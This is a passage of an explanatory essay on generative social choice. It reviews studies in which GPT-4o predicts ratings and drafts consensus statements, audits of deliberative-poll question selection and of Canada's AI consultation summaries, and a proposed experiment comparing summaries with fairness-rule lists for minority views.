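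4. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

Fish and colleagues prove that the selected statements satisfy balanced justified representation, even when compared with every statement anyone could have written. The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. The model can't do either, but this approach at least separates what researchers can prove from what they have to test.

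The order of the steps may be bad for people with unusual views. The software starts with the groups that are easiest to satisfy, so people who agree with nobody tend to be left until the end, when they have to share a statement with whoever else remains.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions and found an average error of 0.93 points. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted which of them liked it more 83% of the time. It was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering software to find the groups and had the model write the statements.

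In August 2024, for a later version of the paper, they asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and produced five statements. They also gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it to write five statements directly. A new sample of 100 people rated both lists, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in whichever way gave the highest average rating:

| | List chosen by the rule | List GPT-4o wrote directly |
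|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group preferring a statement on the other list | 5 | 9 |

For the last row, everyone in the group had to rate the same alternative at or above some level and rate their assigned statement below that level. Neither list had close to the 20 such people needed for a violation.

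The rule did slightly better, but the differences are small enough that another sample might not show them. The ratings from the five people in the last row are more informative. All five felt "exceptionally" represented by a statement on the list GPT-4o wrote directly, which said that abortion should be a crime in all cases. They gave lower ratings to the statement assigned to them from the rule's list. The rule therefore failed to serve a 5% minority that an unguided model had served. This is consistent with the rule's design, because with a list of five statements it guarantees nothing to groups smaller than 20%.

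### Imperfect predictions and shorter statements

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point, the guarantee weakens by two points, and they prove that no other method can avoid this loss. A large group who would all rate some statement "exceptionally" (6) can be sure only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate "very well" (4). If the model finds statements with only half the support of the best possible ones, the smallest protected group doubles from 100 people in 1,000 to 200. GPT-4o's average error was close to one point, so some of its errors must have been larger, and the guarantee in practice is weaker still.

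Their more useful idea for small groups is to limit the number of words instead of the number of statements. Each group is then entitled to words in proportion to its size. If the list can have 500 words, a group of 50 out of 1,000 gets 25, enough for a typical Polis statement. The twenty people with unusual views about grief would get ten words, enough to say "Offer condolences, then send mourners to their family and congregation" but not to explain why.

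Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on comments from 41 people in a Polis conversation about Bowling Green, Kentucky. Average satisfaction was 3.54 out of 6, compared with 3.06 for a list GPT-4o wrote in one attempt. The researchers found that 5% of the alternative statements they tried revealed a violation of the rule, compared with 13% for GPT-4o's list. On three sets of drug reviews, the figures were 10% to 19%, compared with 36% to 65%. The differences are large, but a language model supplied the satisfaction scores and may have made the same errors as the model that chose the statements.

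### When most of the votes are missing

To apply the rule exactly, organisers would need to know what every participant thinks of every statement. Halpern and colleagues report that participants in Taiwan's Uber consultation voted on an average of about 10.6 of the 197 statements, or roughly 5%.

Organisers need to know which statements the same people approve, however many votes they collect on each one. Suppose half the participants approve only statement A, while the other half approve only B and C. Each statement has 50% support, but a list of two must include A, because B and C together would leave half the participants with nothing they approve. Organisers can discover this overlap only from people who have voted on more than one of the three statements.

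Participants who have voted on every statement in a given set can be rare. If 1,000 participants each vote on 40 statements chosen at random from 300, only about 17 will vote on any particular pair, and about two on any particular set of three. Halpern and colleagues prove a discouraging worst-case result for methods that decide in advance which statements to show. For some list lengths, such a method can need an impractical number of voters, growing at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements.

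Their solution is to use early votes to decide what later voters see. The software keeps a provisional list of statements, shows it to new participants alongside promising alternatives, and replaces a statement with an alternative when the votes show that this would improve representation. In the worst case, the number of voters needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

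The researchers simulated this on 13 Polis datasets, with 20 votes per person and lists of 5, 7 or 10 statements. Their best practical version met a demanding standard of representation in 83% of cases. Picking the most approved statements met it in 62%, even with access to every vote. In a mixture of liberal and conservative discussions from Reddit, about a quarter of users approved at most one of the ten most popular comments. A proportional method with full information reduced that share to less than a tenth.

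The simulations needed a complete set of votes, so software estimated the missing ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover statements that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them.

Organisers can at least be open about what they don't know. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, distinguish lists that would satisfy justified representation whatever the missing votes were from lists that only might. With 95% of votes missing, few lists could pass the stricter test, because the missing votes could hide almost any group.

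### Audits of real deliberations

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited 12 sessions of Stanford's Deliberative Polls, including four from Meta's forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. Participants had submitted questions for the experts, and a moderator chose which ones to ask. The paper compared the moderators' choices with lists that GPT-4o wrote to summarise the questions, and with lists of participants' own questions chosen by an optimisation program.

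Their score is the size of the largest group with a justified complaint, divided by *n* ÷ *k*. A score below 1 therefore satisfies the rule, and lower is better. These are the results for the four sessions on AI:

| Session | Questions submitted | Places | Moderator | GPT-4o, average of 100 lists | GPT-4o, best of 100 | Chosen by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
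| 2023, second | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 2024, first | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 2024, second | 175 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In the first 2023 session, a group of about 60 out of 293 people had a justified complaint about the moderator's list, and 27 would have been enough to break the rule. Moderators broke it in six of the 12 sessions. GPT-4o's average list broke it in three and did worse than the moderator's in two. This is some evidence that people don't necessarily choose more fairly than models.

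The program's list scored better than GPT-4o's average list in all 12 sessions, as expected, because the program searched for the list with the best score. The best of GPT-4o's 100 lists matched or beat the program's in six sessions, but in none of the four on AI. Organisers who prefer a model's wording could therefore generate many lists and keep the fairest.

De and colleagues assumed that people like questions whose text resembles their own, rather than asking participants which lists they preferred. That seems reasonable for questions, because people mainly want the experts to address their topic. It would be riskier for opinions, because opposite opinions can have almost the same text, as in "Chatbots should comfort the bereaved" and "Chatbots should not comfort the bereaved."

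Mahajan's (2026) audit of a government consultation, *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, comes closer to comparing summaries with selected statements. It covered 5,253 responses, on two topics, to Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. Officials had used language models to classify the responses, with human review, and published a six-sentence summary of each topic. Mahajan measured how close each response was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the summary. By this measure, the summaries represented the responses 8% to 9% less well, on average, than six randomly chosen responses would have. A set of well-chosen responses also matched the range of opinion better than the official summaries did.

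Mahajan reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on one topic and 15.3% on the other. The study counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls there, so these percentages are little evidence of how well the summaries represented people. The differences between groups are more informative. The summaries excluded 88% of a group who distrusted technology and its oversight, and 79% of a group critical of educational technology, but nobody in a group who wrote about workforce skills.

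Style could explain some of this. An angry comment resembles another comment more than it resembles a civil servant's sentence, even one that reports the comment's point correctly. Mahajan found that tone affected the scores. The results are a good reason to check the summaries with the people who wrote the critical responses, but they don't prove that the officials left those people's arguments out.

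### Intensity, reasons and prediction errors

An approval counts the same whether someone mildly likes a statement or considers it a matter of conscience. The seven-point ratings that Fish and colleagues used help, because a group can object if its members strongly support one statement but get only one they merely accept. But a rating measures how well a statement fits someone's view, and a person can agree "exceptionally" with a statement about chatbot humour without caring much about it. Ratings also don't help a group too small to have a claim to a statement, however strongly its members feel.

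Approvals also leave out reasons. Twenty religious participants and 300 people who find emotional chatbots creepy might all approve "A chatbot shouldn't try to comfort the bereaved." A company that saw only this statement might make the chatbot colder, even though the religious participants wanted it to send bereaved people to their congregations. A good summary could explain the difference in two sentences. Organisers could also print two or three participants' reasons under each statement, though the list would take longer to read.

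The most serious objection to generated statements is that the model may be least accurate at predicting minority views. Suppose 120 of 1,000 people would approve a statement, which entitles them to one of ten places because each place requires 100 supporters. If the model recognises only 60% of them as supporters, it counts 72 and the statement is left out. The group would need about 167 members to reach 100 predicted supporters. Lindeboom, Grossi and Brehm (2025) found in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* that their selection methods still worked well on Polis data when a small share of votes was wrong. But those errors could affect any vote, whereas a model's errors may be concentrated on one group.

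Flechtner argues that models are weak at predicting preferences on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most useful. The abortion study is partial evidence against this, because its predictions were fairly accurate on a highly contested topic. Flechtner's evidence comes from models deliberating among themselves, while Fish and colleagues gave the model detailed answers that took people a median of 26 minutes to write. Participants who write two sentences about chatbots will give the model much less information. Fish and colleagues also didn't report accuracy separately for people with rare views.

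Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify" when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on the finished list and on each other's statements, and organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. Suppose each of 1,000 people votes on all 10 selected statements and a random 20 of 300 others. At eight or nine seconds per vote, this takes between four and five minutes. Each of the 300 statements gets about 67 votes. Because these voters also judged the whole list, the organisers can estimate how many people approve a statement but nothing on the list. An estimate of 10% could be off by about 7 points, so they should show the most suspicious statements to more people before drawing conclusions.

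A published rule can also invite manipulation. Syed and colleagues simulated voters who each saw a few arguments before deciding. When a coordinated group flooded the system with similar arguments, the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34%, or to 44% when the rule considered how many different people had written the arguments. Organisers should therefore limit how many statements each person can submit, and check for duplicate accounts.

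### A comparison that would settle the matter

None of these studies asked people with minority views to compare a prose summary with a list chosen by a fairness rule. A company could do so by collecting opinions on about 20 questions about chatbot behaviour and having participants vote on enough of the same statements to show which views are rare.

For each question, the company would produce four texts of 500 words. The first would be an ordinary AI summary, and the second a summary by the same model, told to include uncommon views. The third would be a list of participants' own statements chosen by the balanced rule, and the fourth a list of generated statements. Participants would see the texts in random order and rate how well each represented them, without being told how the company had produced it. They would probably recognise the lists, but they wouldn't know which method produced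 which list.

The company should report the ratings separately for people whose views have 10%, 5% and 2% support. To have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between two of the texts on a five-point scale, it needs about 180 people in each category, assuming the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That requires about 3,600 participants for views with 5% support and about 9,000 for views with 2% support. The second summary matters most, because a simple instruction to include uncommon views might help small groups as much as a fairness rule would.

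A second test would use readers who hadn't taken part, such as the company's policy staff. After reading one of the four texts, they would write down what each minority wants and why, and members of that minority would grade the answers. Readers might learn more about what people want from a list, and more about why they want it from a summary.
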